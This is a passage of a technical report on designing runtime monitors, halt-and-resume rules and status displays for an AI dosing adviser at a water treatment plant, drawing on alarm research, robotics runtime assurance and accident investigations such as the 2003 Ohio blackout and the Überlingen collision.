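In the Berlin experiments, the alarm was usually the only information people had, whereas a security screener also has the X-ray image. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had graduate students search images of baggage for guns, knives, scissors and cutters with help from a simulated detector. Three in ten images contained a forbidden item. The detector was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, with six students at each level.

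Every student judged 100 images with binary advice from the detector ("Danger" or "Safe") and 100 with graded advice, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain verdicts. At 90 percent reliability, the detector alone had a sensitivity (d′) of 2.56. Students reached about 2.8 with its binary advice but only 1.87 with its graded advice. If their errors were spread evenly, they judged about 92 percent of images correctly with binary advice and 82 percent with graded advice. A student who copied the detector every time would have got 90 percent.

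The graded messages made a difference on few images, because at this reliability 84 images in 100 got a plain "Danger" or "Safe" and only 16 got one of the less certain messages. Zhou suggests that the extra messages added stress and confusion and gave students more chances to make mistakes, but the study didn't measure either effect. Zhou recommends graded advice for unreliable detectors and binary advice for reliable ones.

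The evidence for the first half of that recommendation is weak. Based on the variance in Zhou's analysis, the difference in d′ between two kinds of advice in a group of six has a margin of error of about 0.6. At 90 percent reliability, the difference was about 1.0, so binary advice was probably better there, by 0.4 to 1.6. At 70 and 80 percent reliability, neither kind of advice was significantly better, but a difference of 0.5 would probably have gone undetected. For comparison, the detector itself improved by only 0.63 between those two levels.

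Comparisons between reliability levels are weaker still, because they involve different students. Zhou reports that performance with graded advice peaked at 80 percent reliability and then fell, but the differences among the three groups were not significant. With six students in a group, one or two unusually good searchers could produce such a peak. Zhou also excluded one student for scoring below the detector, which is awkward because the study's main finding is a group average below the detector. Zhou does not explain why two more of the 21 students recruited are missing from the analysis.

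### Checking makes room for a third state

Most people in the Berlin experiments could only repair a container or leave it alone. With two possible actions, there is one break-even point, so two warning states are enough to show which action is better. A third state becomes useful when the operator has a third option, such as checking before acting.

Half of the participants in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment could check an alarm by clicking to open a picture of the container, which showed 15 green marks if it was sound and 16 if it was faulty. Among these participants, those with the binary alarm checked 92 percent of alarms. Those with the three-stage alarm also checked 92 percent of warnings, but only 37 percent of red alarms, and repaired the rest without checking. Both groups made similarly few wrong decisions. The three-stage group completed more orders, so here the extra stage saved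 time rather than preventing errors.

That saving may not be reliable. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, ran two further studies in which people could check alerts. When checking was more costly, the three-stage alarm had no advantage over a binary one. If its advantage came from avoiding checks, it should have helped more in that condition. Changing the proportion of warnings to alarms also did not affect performance.

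The logic of a third state still holds for an operator who weighs the costs correctly. If a check always gives the right answer, it is worth making when

predictive value × cost of a miss > cost of a check

and it is better to act without checking when

(1 − predictive value) × cost of a false alert < cost of a check

Suppose a jar test at the water plant carries a loss of 1 unit, switching to a cautious fallback dose when the AI's dose was sound carries a loss of 5, and leaving an unsound dose in use carries a loss of 500. The operator should order a jar test when the chance of an unsound dose is between 0.2 and 80 percent, and switch at once when it is above 80 percent.

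In a storm, the plant's warning is right 46 percent of the time and its critical state 95 percent, so the warning calls for a jar test and the critical state for the fallback dose. In dry weather, the warning is right 1.6 percent of the time and the critical state 27 percent. Both states then call for a jar test, so the critical state doesn't change what the operator should do.

The same costs also give limits on forecast error. In a storm, the operator should order a test at an error of about 4.8 percent and switch at about 9.9 percent. In dry weather, the limits are about 7.5 and 12.5 percent. The plant's fixed critical limit of 10 percent therefore suits storms, but on dry days it withholds many sound doses that a jar test would have confirmed.

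## When should the system halt its outputs, and when may they resume?

When forecast error passes 10 percent, the water plant's display replaces the recommended dose with a notice. The designers could instead have left the dose on the screen with a critical mark beside it, shown a dose from a simpler method, or kept showing the last dose that passed every check.

In one example from the Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers*, a medical AI stops recommending diagnoses when its confidence drops below 85 percent, its error rate exceeds 2 percent or it responds too slowly. In another, a recommendation engine switches to a simpler algorithm when the complex model degrades. The Institute also warns that false alerts can interrupt a service and do more harm than the faults they are meant to prevent, especially when time is short.

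### Weighing a wrong output against no output

Suppose the operator uses any dose on the screen. Showing it then costs, on average, the chance that it is wrong (q) times the harm of a wrong dose (H). If the system withholds it, the operator has to work unaided, which means some chance of getting the dose wrong (e) plus the cost of the delay and extra work (D). Withholding is better when

(q − e) × H > D

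If the operator alone would do no better than the AI, a halt makes no sense, however harmful a wrong dose is.

The table applies the rule to the time before a jar test result comes back. It uses the earlier cost units, in which an unsound dose costs 500, and sets D at 5. The 95 and 27 percent figures come from the earlier calculation of how often the critical state is right, and the other percentages are assumptions.

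| Breach | Chance the AI is wrong | Chance the operator alone is wrong | (q − e) × H | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error above 10%, storm, experienced operator | 95% | 20% | 375 | Withhold |
| Error above 10%, dry weather, experienced operator | 27% | 5% | 110 | Withhold |
| Error above 10%, dry weather, new operator | 27% | 40% | −65 | Show with a warning |
| Sensor reading 75 seconds old, experienced operator | 0.2% | 5% | −24 | Show with a warning |

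An unsound dose might do only a tenth as much harm in the 50 minutes a jar test takes, but the four choices would be the same.

A simpler fallback method that is wrong with probability f has an expected loss of f × H. If f were 10 percent in the storm, that loss would be 50, compared with 105 for the experienced operator working alone and 475 for the AI.

The operator's error rate is the hardest of these numbers to get. Designers should measure it with the halt notice on the screen, because clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues chose differently with a deferral notice than with no AI. Operators may also distrust a dose with a critical mark beside it, in which case the expected harm from showing it is less than q × H.

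### Why the last good value can mislead

Holding the last good value can leave the operator with the wrong dose, although it means there is always a number on the screen. At 11:25 on the rainy morning, the last dose displayed was 38 milligrams, but the jar test gave 46. A display that froze at 38 would have kept the dose 17 percent too low.

Going back to the last dose before the warning would not have helped. The water takes two hours to cross the settling basin, so the green light at 10:35 reflected doses from before 08:35 and did not show whether the dose then on the screen was right. The last dose the plant could be sure of was the 24 milligrams from around 08:00, which was right for a river at 12 NTU but barely half of what the water needed by late morning.

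Holding a value works for a short interruption, such as when the reading arrived 75 seconds old. Designers can work out how long to hold it by dividing the acceptable error by the fastest rate at which the right answer changes. The right dose rose by 22 milligrams in three and a half hours that morning, or about 0.1 milligrams a minute. At that rate, a held dose of 24 milligrams would be 2.4 milligrams too low, or 10 percent of its own value, after about 23 minutes. The dose probably rose faster than that at times, so it would be safer for the display to drop the held value after ten minutes.

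### Fallbacks in aircraft and robots

Engineers who build aircraft and robots use the term runtime assurance for replacing a suspect component while the system runs. Most of it follows the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. In this design, a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify operates the machine. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to a simpler, verified controller before the machine leaves its safe region.

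The evidence here concerns machines that act on their own, whose monitors mostly check the state of the machine rather than the quality of the AI. But the unverified part of such a system can be almost anything, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists a neural network, complex control software and even a human pilot as examples.

The system has to switch to its fallback while the fallback can still keep the situation safe. In *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), the decision module checks at fixed intervals whether the robot could leave the safe region before the next check. If so, the safe controller takes over. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a path-following system in which the main controller's next action goes ahead only if at least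 one of several fallbacks could recover from the result. Designers of decision-support systems can apply this principle by asking whether the operator could still find a dose in time if the advice disappeared now.

The fallback can be much more limited than the component it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a basic feature of Simplex, since the safe controller only has to keep the system safe. For example, when the helicopter weight estimator by Valot and colleagues marks its output as invalid, the pessimistic sum that helicopters use today could replace it.

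But a fallback must not share the fault of the system it replaces. *GURU* cites operating experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main worry is software faults common to every identical copy, and the established defense is a backup of a different design. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, similarly gives priority to responses that do not rely on the failed component. At the water plant, a second copy of the AI would have made the same error, and so would a table of doses by turbidity, because the problem was organic matter. A table of doses by organic matter is a real alternative, provided that someone measures the organic matter.

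*GURU* reports work on runtime assurance for flight control and spacecraft. In aviation, EASA's guidance and the process standard that the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE are developing both require independent verification of learned components. Runtime assurance gives a strong guarantee because engineers verify the fallback in advance. An operator with a jar test has no such verification and needs 50 minutes, while a flight computer needs a fraction of a second. If a human takeover takes longer than the remaining safety margin, *Physical AI* calls for a safe waiting behavior. At the water plant, that could be the cautious dose, which carries a loss of 5 units if the AI was right.

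Some systems have a sequence of fallbacks. The robot in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) first tries a safe stop, then a short reverse to its last workable position, then a new plan, and finally asks a person to take control. Its designers want the frequency of each step reported with the collision rate, because a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is not useful. A plant should likewise report how many hours a month its AI was unavailable and how many unsound doses it stopped.

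### Waiting before a halt

A monitor that halts on a single bad reading will also halt on every glitch. An on-delay makes it wait until the breach has lasted for a set time or a set number of readings. If each reading has a 5 percent chance of a false alert and the readings are independent, the chance of three in a row is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or about 0.01 percent

At one reading every five minutes, that cuts false alerts from about 14 a day to about one a month.

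The third reading comes ten minutes after the first, so waiting for it means the operator sees unsound advice for ten minutes longer, and the monitor never halts the system for a breach that ends sooner. If each reading independently catches a real problem 95 percent of the time, the first three will all catch it only 86 percent of the time.

The gain also depends on successive false alerts being independent. If one false alert raises the chance of another at the next reading from 5 to 60 percent, the chance of three in a row is 1.8 percent, more than a hundred times higher than if they were independent. Two successive values of the plant's hour-long average error share eleven of their twelve forecasts, so an on-delay of three readings would remove far fewer false halts than if the readings were independent. The delay works better for the age of sensor readings. If the monitor checked that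 criterion every 20 seconds and waited for three breaches, the reading that arrived 75 seconds old would not have caused a halt.

Hospitals have good data on on-delays, though for alarms about patients and not about an AI. Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009), in *Improving alarm performance in the medical intensive care unit using delays*, found that clinicians ignored 41 percent of alarms. According to Pierson's summary of the study in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, each room had about six alarms an hour, and staff acted on only 23 percent within five minutes. Pierson also reports that the team calculated that requiring a change to last 19 seconds would remove 67 percent of the ignored and ineffective alarms. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites an analysis of 316,688 trauma care alarms in which a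 two-second delay would have cut the number by 25 percent and a five-second delay by 49 percent.

These figures come from recorded alarms, so they show how many alarms would disappear, not how patients would be affected. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* gives the same caution about its own estimates, which it calls hypothetical maximums. An extra ten-second delay might have cut low-oxygen alarms by 42 percent and slow-heartbeat alarms by 55 percent, but low-blood-pressure alarms by only 11 percent, probably because a cuff takes one reading at a time and waiting ten seconds does not produce another.

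Designers should choose the delay and the threshold together. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) does this for a model that predicts whether a business process will end badly. The system alerts only after the predicted risk has stayed above a threshold for a set number of events, and a search finds the best combination of threshold and event count.

Under the error distributions used earlier to set the plant's threshold, alerting on a single reading above 9.3 percent falsely flags 0.4 percent of sound doses and catches 64 percent of unsound ones. Requiring three independent readings above 6 percent gives the same false-alert rate but catches 93 percent of unsound doses. The plant would have to wait hours for three independent averages, so it could use this rule only to detect a slow decline in the model.

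### Ending a halt: hysteresis

The plant halts the dose output when the error rises above 10 percent and resumes it only when the error falls below 6 percent. Using two limits in this way is called hysteresis. If a single 10 percent limit both started and ended a halt, an error hovering around 10 percent would make the dose appear and disappear, and the operator might set the pump to it while it was displayed. The table shows seven readings taken half an hour apart.

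| Forecast error | One limit at 10% | Halt above 10%, resume below 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8% | Dose shown | Dose shown |
| 10.2% | Halt | Halt |
| 9.7% | Dose shown | Halt |
| 10.1% | Halt | Halt |
| 9.6% | Dose shown | Halt |
| 7.5% | Dose shown | Halt |
| 5.8% | Dose shown | Dose shown |

A reading of 9.7 percent is less reassuring after a halt than before one. In a storm, the critical state is right 95 percent of the time, so after a halt the odds are 19 to 1 that the AI's doses are unsound. Unsound doses produce an error below 10 percent half the time, and sound doses nearly always do. If river conditions haven't changed, a new independent reading below 10 percent still leaves a 90 percent chance that the doses are unsound. A reading below 6 percent reduces that chance to 34 percent, and a second independent one reduces it to about 1 percent. Readings an hour apart share no forecasts,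 so the plant could resume after two such readings below 6 percent.

A lower limit for resuming can delay the restart of a fully recovered model. Such a model would meet a 3 percent limit on only 31 percent of readings, compared with 84 percent for a 6 percent limit.

Resuming cautiously delays the return of sound advice. Suppose the organic matter clears and individual forecast errors drop at once from 12 to 4 percent. The drop first appears in the measurements two hours later. The hourly average then takes 15 minutes to fall below 10 percent and 45 minutes to fall below 6 percent, and the second reading takes another hour. The operator therefore gets the advice back about three hours and 45 minutes after it became sound, compared with two hours and 15 minutes under a single 10 percent limit. A jar test could show much sooner that the AI is right again.

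Robots use formal versions of the same idea. Desai and colleagues define a smaller "safer" region inside the safe one, and the decision module returns control to the high-performance controller only when the robot is in that smaller region. Control theory also uses a minimum dwell time, the shortest time the fallback must stay in control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a delivery robot that must stay within one meter of its path on a two-meter sidewalk. The learned controller regains control only when its next action is safe and the dwell time has passed. Without that wait, rapid switching between two controllers can destabilize a robot even if each is stable alone.

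### Automatic resumption or manual reset

Once the conditions for resuming hold, the software can restore the advice by itself or wait for a person to approve it.

Industrial safety systems tend to leave the decision to resume to a person. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for process plants (IEC, 2003) requires a system that has put a process into a safe state to keep it there until someone initiates a reset, unless the plant's safety specification directs otherwise. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007), staff make a related check of reactor protection systems, looking for "seal-in" features, which let a protective action run to completion.

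Both rules concern hazards in a physical process, but part of the reasoning also applies to systems that give advice. If the error had fallen to 9.9 percent just as the jar-test result arrived, and the AI's dose had reappeared, an operator in a hurry might have used it and ignored the laboratory. A manual reset also lets a person consider facts that the monitor cannot check, such as whether the rain upstream has stopped. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) allows a robot to resume only after the problem is resolved and someone has renewed its authority to act.

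Automatic resumption avoids unnecessary delay. Desai and colleagues built a safe way to return control automatically because a robot that stays with its slower controller loses performance for no benefit. *Physical AI* notes that ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people, permits automatic resumption after some protective stops under defined conditions. The IEC's rule also allows exceptions, and the IEC has designers specify the requirements for a reset and the highest acceptable rate of false shutdowns. If late sensor readings halted the plant's AI five times a day and the operator took ten minutes to notice and reset each halt, the advice would be missing for 50 minutes a day. An operator who approves five harmless resets every day may also start approving them without checking.

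Whether outputs resume automatically or wait for a person should depend on what the criterion for resuming proves. A fresh sensor reading proves that the data are no longer stale, so the software can restore the dose without approval. A low forecast error is only indirect evidence that the AI's current dose is sound, whereas a person can check the dose directly with a jar test. Restarting the software gives no evidence about the state of the river. *Physical AI* distinguishes restarting software from recovering the physical state. It also distinguishes reaching safety, recovering the ability to do the task, and resuming the task, because a robot can achieve one without the next.

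Automatic resumption also needs a cap. *CRRL* (2026), which tests recovery methods on simulated self-driving cars, limits the number of recoveries in each run so that a car cannot stall and recover forever. The plant could allow three automatic resumptions per criterion per day and then require a person to resume the outputs, because a sensor that drops out four times in a day probably has a fault that needs repair. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes a similar escalation, in which a breach of a hard limit narrows what the system may do, a persistent breach brings in a conservative policy, and a sustained high-risk state requires a person's approval before the system acts.

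### The hand-over questions in the York guidance

Teams that build these rules can work from the University of York's health care guidance, *Handling change during operation*, which mainly covers AI that acts by itself, such as software that adjusts an insulin infusion. Clinicians who no longer take part in each decision may lose track of the patient's situation and be poorly prepared to take over. The operator's error rate, e, would then be higher than in a test of fresh, practiced staff.

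The guidance leaves the answers to each organization. The table fills them in for the water plant's forecast-error criterion.

| What the team must define | The water plant's answer |
|---|---|
| Soft limit, which the AI may cross but which signals a coming hand-over | 8 percent |
| Hard limit, which it must never exceed | 10 percent |
| Transfer state, meaning what the AI does during the hand-over and for how long | It keeps recommending doses beside the warning for at most 50 minutes, while the laboratory runs a jar test |
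| Safe state, meaning what the AI does after the hand-over | Hot standby: it keeps forecasting, but the operator does not see its doses |
| Re-engagement criteria | Two readings below 6 percent an hour apart, or an AI dose within 10 percent of a new jar test, and the operator's approval |
| Audit log | The criterion and its value, the inputs, the last dose shown, the jar-test result, and who approved the resumption |

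The University of York gives three options for the transfer state: the AI can carry on, hold its output steady, or return to the previous output known to be safe. With insulin, the last two have the same weakness as a held coagulant dose, because a rate that suited a patient before a meal may be wrong afterward.

The safe state can be "off" or hot standby. The forecast-error criterion requires hot standby, because error cannot be measured if the AI makes no forecasts. The software must also forecast for the dose the operator actually set. If the operator doses at 46 while the hidden AI forecasts the result of dosing at 38, the error will stay high even if the model accurately predicts how the water responds to a given dose.

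The operator taking over needs a short version of the log at the moment of the halt to understand the situation quickly. After a year, the plant's staff can use the full log to compare each halt with the jar test that followed, count the unnecessary halts, and replace the guessed values of q and e with measured ones. The University of York also recommends practicing the hand-over, both in simulation and in the real workplace. A drill at the plant could show whether a night-shift operator really gets a jar-test result in 50 minutes.

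## What should the status display show?

An operator who returns to the water plant's control room at noon and finds the dose panel empty can't tell whether the monitor halted the advice, a technician took the model offline, or the software that fills the panel crashed. A green light that has been on since 06:00 is worse. It looks the same whether every criterion still holds or the monitor stopped working at 06:01, and unlike an empty panel, it doesn't prompt the operator to check.

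### Five states that must look different

Two situations need different displays if the operator should act differently in them. At the water plant, this test gives five states:

| State | Criteria | Dose on the screen | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within criteria | All checked, all hold | Shown | Uses the dose |
| Intermediate warning | One is near its limit | Shown beside the warning | Orders a jar test |
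| Critical | One has failed | Shown with a critical mark | Checks the dose before using it |
| Halted | Usually one has failed | Withheld, with the reason | Finds a dose another way |
| Monitor off or failed | At least one is unchecked | Shown, marked "not checked" | Orders jar tests on a schedule |

Losing the monitor does not by itself make the AI's doses less reliable, so the chance that an unchecked dose is unsound is just the base rate. In both dry weather and storms, that rate is lower than the error rate assumed earlier for an experienced operator working alone, so the rule for halts favors leaving the dose on the screen. The exception is a fault that affects both the monitor and the AI, such as a network failure that stops the monitor and also feeds the AI old readings.

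Three accident investigations show what happens when the fifth state looks like the first. The software in these cases monitored power lines or aircraft rather than an AI, but a silent monitor poses the same problem in any system.

### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, ran its grid with a computer system that collected readings from the lines and raised an alarm when a reading passed a limit or a line switched off. At 14:14 the alarm software froze while processing an event, but the rest of the system kept collecting valid readings.

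The operators could still see those readings, but only by searching through many screens. They received no new alarms, and nothing in the control room showed that the alarms had stopped. At 14:32 a neighboring utility phoned about a line that had tripped and reconnected. The operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Between 15:05 and 15:41 three major lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, and the operators did not notice the first two at the time.

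The main server failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54. Each failure automatically paged the computer staff, who did not tell the operators. The staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running, but the alarm software was still frozen. The staff learned that the alarms weren't working when an operator told them at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. Meanwhile, the pens on the control room's paper charts had been drawing the last valid value as a flat line, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

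The North American Electric Reliability Council's final report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames the decisions of people and organizations. That is fair, since a status light would not have fixed FirstEnergy's failure to trim the trees near its power lines. But the alarm software had also failed before that day, and FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn operators when it did.

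### The heartbeat signal

A monitor that has failed can't report its own failure, so another component has to detect it. The usual method is a heartbeat, a short message that the monitor sends at fixed intervals while it is working. The display runs its own timer and restarts it at every heartbeat. If the timer runs out, the display replaces the green light with "not checked".

The timer should allow for lost messages. Suppose the plant's monitor sends a heartbeat every 20 seconds, or 4,320 a day, and the network loses 1 percent of them at random. A display that reacted to one missing heartbeat would falsely report a dead monitor about 43 times a day. Waiting for two in a row cuts that to once every two or three days, and waiting for three cuts it to once in seven or eight months. With three, the operator learns of a real failure after a minute instead of 40 seconds, which hardly matters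 at a water plant.

What a heartbeat proves depends on which part of the software sends it. A heartbeat from FirstEnergy's restarted server would have continued even though the alarm software was not running, so it would not have revealed the failure. The plant's monitor should therefore send a heartbeat only after it has checked every criterion. In each cycle, it can also test the rule on an invented forecast error of 50 percent and withhold the heartbeat if the result is not "critical". This test shows that the rule still works, but it does not check the sensors.

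The display can freeze too. A line such as "last check 10:35:20" reveals a freeze only to someone who compares it with a clock, and the flat lines in Ohio suggest that people don't. A small separate lamp with its own timer and power supply is more reliable if it sounds an alarm when the display computer stops sending signals. The lamp can also fail, but staff can easily test it every shift by pulling out a cable.

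### When only part of the monitor is off

A monitor can also lose one function while the rest keeps working, and a heartbeat from the working part would look normal. A Zurich air traffic controller was in this situation on the night of July 1, 2002, when two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board.

The Zurich radar system had a short-term conflict alert, which warned controllers on the screen, and at night also by loudspeaker, when two aircraft were getting too close. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, technicians switched the controllers' screens to a fallback mode at 21:13 for planned work. In that mode the visual alert did not work. The controller knew he was in fallback mode and that it required more distance between aircraft, but he did not know that he had lost the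 visual alert. The written notice mentioned the mode but did not explain this effect, neither controller on the night shift had read the notice, and nothing on the screen showed that the alert was unavailable.

The controller could see both aircraft on his radar. But he was working alone, and an unexpected third aircraft kept drawing him to a second workstation, which FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* puts ten feet away. The visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, almost two minutes before he acted. The loudspeaker alert did sound once, 32 seconds before the collision, but it required no acknowledgment and nobody in the room heard it. By then he had told one aircraft to descend, and the other was descending on the advice of its own collision-avoidance system.

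The label "fallback" was part of the problem because it covered two different levels of protection. The mode had removed only the visual conflict alert, but if the main radar computer had failed, it would have removed the loudspeaker alert as well. A label such as "no visual conflict alert" would have been more useful.

Status information was also missing when the telephones came back into service. Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose own system had flagged the conflict, tried eleven times to call Zurich while the lines were down for the same work. The lines came back 55 seconds before the collision, and several calls then rang unanswered. The BFU thinks the Zurich controller very probably ignored them because nobody had told him that the phones worked again.

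On August 6, 1997, a Korean Air jumbo jet flew into a hill about three miles short of Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The radar there had a minimum safe altitude warning, which alerts controllers when an aircraft is too low so that they can tell the pilots. *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), from the US accident investigators at the NTSB, describes how staff deliberately restricted the warning because it had produced many nuisance alerts. They limited it to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out, less than 4 percent of the area it could have covered. Staff meant the change to be temporary. It took effect in February 1995, and an inspection that July recorded that the function was operating but inhibited. A new software version in 1996 carried the restriction over.

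The warning system gave no alert for the Korean Air flight. To a controller, this looked the same as if the aircraft had been at a safe height, and the pilots could not see the system. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) lists the captain's poorly prepared and flown approach, and his crew's failure to challenge it, as the probable cause, and the inhibited warning system as a contributing factor. After the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adjusted the settings and restored the function within 17 days, but it still produced about 18 nuisance alarms a day.

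The same flight shows that a status indicator can leave users unsure whether a reading is valid. The airport's glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway, was out of service. The crew had been told, and an "off" flag should have covered the captain's glideslope needle, yet in the last minutes he asked again whether the glideslope was working. The NTSB considers it possible that stray radio signals moved the needle at times. A flag beside a moving needle gives the pilot conflicting signs, which is a reason to remove a withheld dose from the screen instead of printing "invalid" next to it.

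A status display should list each criterion separately. If a technician turns off the plant's check on input ranges, the indicator should read "2 of 3 criteria checked" in place of the green light, and show which check is off, who turned it off and when it will turn back on. The check should turn back on automatically. Aviation has a similar rule for cockpit alerts. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) requires "a clear and unmistakable annunciation" when a crew suppresses an alert, and the suppression control must not be one that pilots could operate by habit.

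### What a message should contain

Once the display shows the right state, the operator needs to know what to do about it. Here is a bad message for the halt at 11:25:

> ERROR: AI confidence low. Output unavailable. Contact administrator. [OK]

The criterion that failed was forecast error, not confidence. "Unavailable" could equally describe a crash. The message gives no time, and the administrator can't supply a dose. If the operator presses OK, the only explanation disappears. A better message has six parts:

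| Part | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| What is withheld | AI DOSE WITHHELD |
| Criterion breached | Forecast error too high |
| By how much | 10.2% (limit 10%) |
| Since when | 11:25; warning since 10:40; doses since about 08:25 may be wrong |
| What to do | Get a dose by jar test. The pump is still at 38 mg/L, which no test has confirmed |
| Who may reset | Shift operator, once the conditions for resuming hold |

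The time 08:25 allows for the hour-long average and the two-hour delay in the settling basin. Without this line, an operator might assume the trouble began at 11:25 and check only the water dosed since then.

The line about the pump helps keep users from taking the empty panel to mean "no change needed", as some clinicians may have taken the deferral notice in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. The message should also make clear that the fault is in the AI, so that nobody treats a water problem that may not exist.

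Six parts are a lot to read under pressure. The first and fifth should be in large type and should be enough on their own for an operator to act correctly. Any spoken alert should use the same words as the display. DOT (2013), human-factors guidance for cockpits from the US Department of Transportation, recommends consistency between the visual and auditory parts of an alert.

The other states need shorter messages. An intermediate warning could read "Forecast error 8.1% (limit 10%). Order a jar test." If the monitor stops running, the display could show "No checks since 14:14. Dose shown but unchecked. Order a jar test every hour." That message has to reach the operator as well as the technicians, since in Ohio only the technicians were paged.

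### Colors, sounds and priorities

Different industries rank alerts in different ways:

| Field | What sets the priority | Colors, from highest priority | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (14 CFR 25.1322) | How soon the crew must know and act | Red; amber or yellow; anything but red or green | Top two levels must reach two senses |
| Medical devices (IEC 60601-1-8) | How bad the harm could be and how soon it could come | Flashing red; flashing yellow; steady cyan or yellow | More pulses for higher priority |
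| Process plants (IEC 62682) | Consequence and time to respond | Set by each plant | Set by each plant |

The aviation rule defines three alert levels. A warning requires the crew to know and respond immediately. A caution requires them to know immediately and respond afterward, and an advisory requires awareness and may require a later response. The rule also limits other uses of red, amber and yellow in the cockpit and requires alerts to clear when their cause does. On a single-color display, designers must distinguish the levels in another way, such as by shape or position.

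IEC 62682 extends ISA-18.2 and keeps its rule that an alarm must require a response. A return to green requires no response, so it should not trigger a sound. The display must still show it, or operators will keep ignoring a system that is working again, as the controller in Zurich probably did with his phones. The process standards also name three ways to turn an alarm off on purpose. An operator can shelve it for a limited time, a design rule can suppress it in certain conditions, or maintenance staff can take it out of service. The plant has to track each of these as a separate state, and Guam had no such tracking.

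Under the aviation rule, a halt of the AI's advice at the water plant is a caution, because the pump keeps running and the operator has time to get a jar test. The halt alert should therefore be amber with a sound, and so should the intermediate warning. Red should be reserved for the plant's own emergencies, such as a chlorine leak. If a failed AI criterion and a leak both turn the same corner of the room red, the operator has to read the text to learn which one can wait, and there may be no time for that during a burst of alarms.

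Two amber states are easy to confuse, but words and layout can separate them because a halt removes the dose from the screen and a warning leaves it there. A critical state that still shows the dose is harder to distinguish from a warning, so it needs its own symbol as well as the word "critical". Red is right for the critical state when a wrong output can do harm within seconds, as with an adviser in a cockpit.

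Sounding an alert for every amber state is practical only if the warning threshold is sensible. With the threshold at 6 percent forecast error, the alert would sound needlessly several times a day at the plant.

The closest thing in a cockpit to an alert about an AI is a failure flag, a mark on the main flight display that means pilots should disregard a reading. Aviation has still not fully settled how to treat such signals about an instrument itself. According to an FAA document, a team from several aviation authorities met fifteen times to agree on a policy for these flags.

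### A rulebook from a particle accelerator

Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory, is replacing its accelerator control system and has written rules for every screen. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) puts the control room operators first. Engineers and physicists use the same system, but the guide recommends meeting their needs with optional layers, because a screen built equally for everyone becomes harder for operators to use. At the water plant, this would put the dose and its status on the operator's screen and the internal values that a data scientist wants on a separate page.

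*Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Digital Control System* (Hill, Polzin and colleagues, 2023, an earlier edition) divides screens into two levels. Large overview displays, which the whole crew can see, should show degrading, abnormal or emergency conditions at a glance, while operators work from more detailed screens. An AI's status should appear on both, because an operator on another page would miss a halt notice shown only on the dosing page.

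The same edition allows each color only one meaning and criticizes one of the laboratory's own screens, which used teal for both a "clear" status and ordinary headings. An operator looking for that status would have had to ignore teal text all over the page. A water plant has the same problem if its pump diagrams use green for "running" and a status light uses green for "within criteria". The light could be green while the pump is off, or the reverse. Labels help, and so does showing normal states in gray, but a gray light is easier to mistake for a dead one, which makes the heartbeat even more necessary. Designers should also check colors in the actual room because, as DOT notes, amber must still look amber under the operators' lighting.

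Fermilab bases these rules on interviews with its operators, earlier standards and general design principles. The rules are credible as professional practice, but they do not show how many alerts operators would miss under a different scheme.

### When nobody responds

A clear message doesn't help if the operator is asleep or out of the room. The standard solution on ships is the bridge navigational watch alarm, which switches on with the autopilot. Every 3 to 12 minutes a light flashes, and the officer on watch has to press a button or move in front of a sensor. If the officer doesn't respond within 15 seconds, an alarm sounds on the bridge. After another 15 seconds it sounds in the cabins of the captain or first officer, and if neither cancels it within 90 seconds to 3 minutes, it sounds where other crew members are. If the officer falls asleep just after pressing the button and nobody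 cancels the alarm, it reaches the rest of the crew 5 to 15½ minutes later.

Such a schedule needs enough time to work. Five minutes is acceptable for a ship in open water, but at Überlingen the loudspeaker alert came 32 seconds before the collision and the second controller was resting in a lounge out of earshot, so no sequence of calls would have helped. Escalating the visual alert could have helped, because it would have come two minutes earlier, but it was not working.

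At the water plant, a halt could sound an alarm in the control room immediately, ring the operator's phone after two minutes and call the shift supervisor after five. Pressing a button would stop these alerts, but the operator could then take a phone call and forget the jar test. The plant therefore needs a second timer that only a laboratory result can stop. A jar test takes 50 minutes, so the supervisor's phone should ring again if no new dose is in the system an hour after the halt.

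## How do alerts change where operators look?

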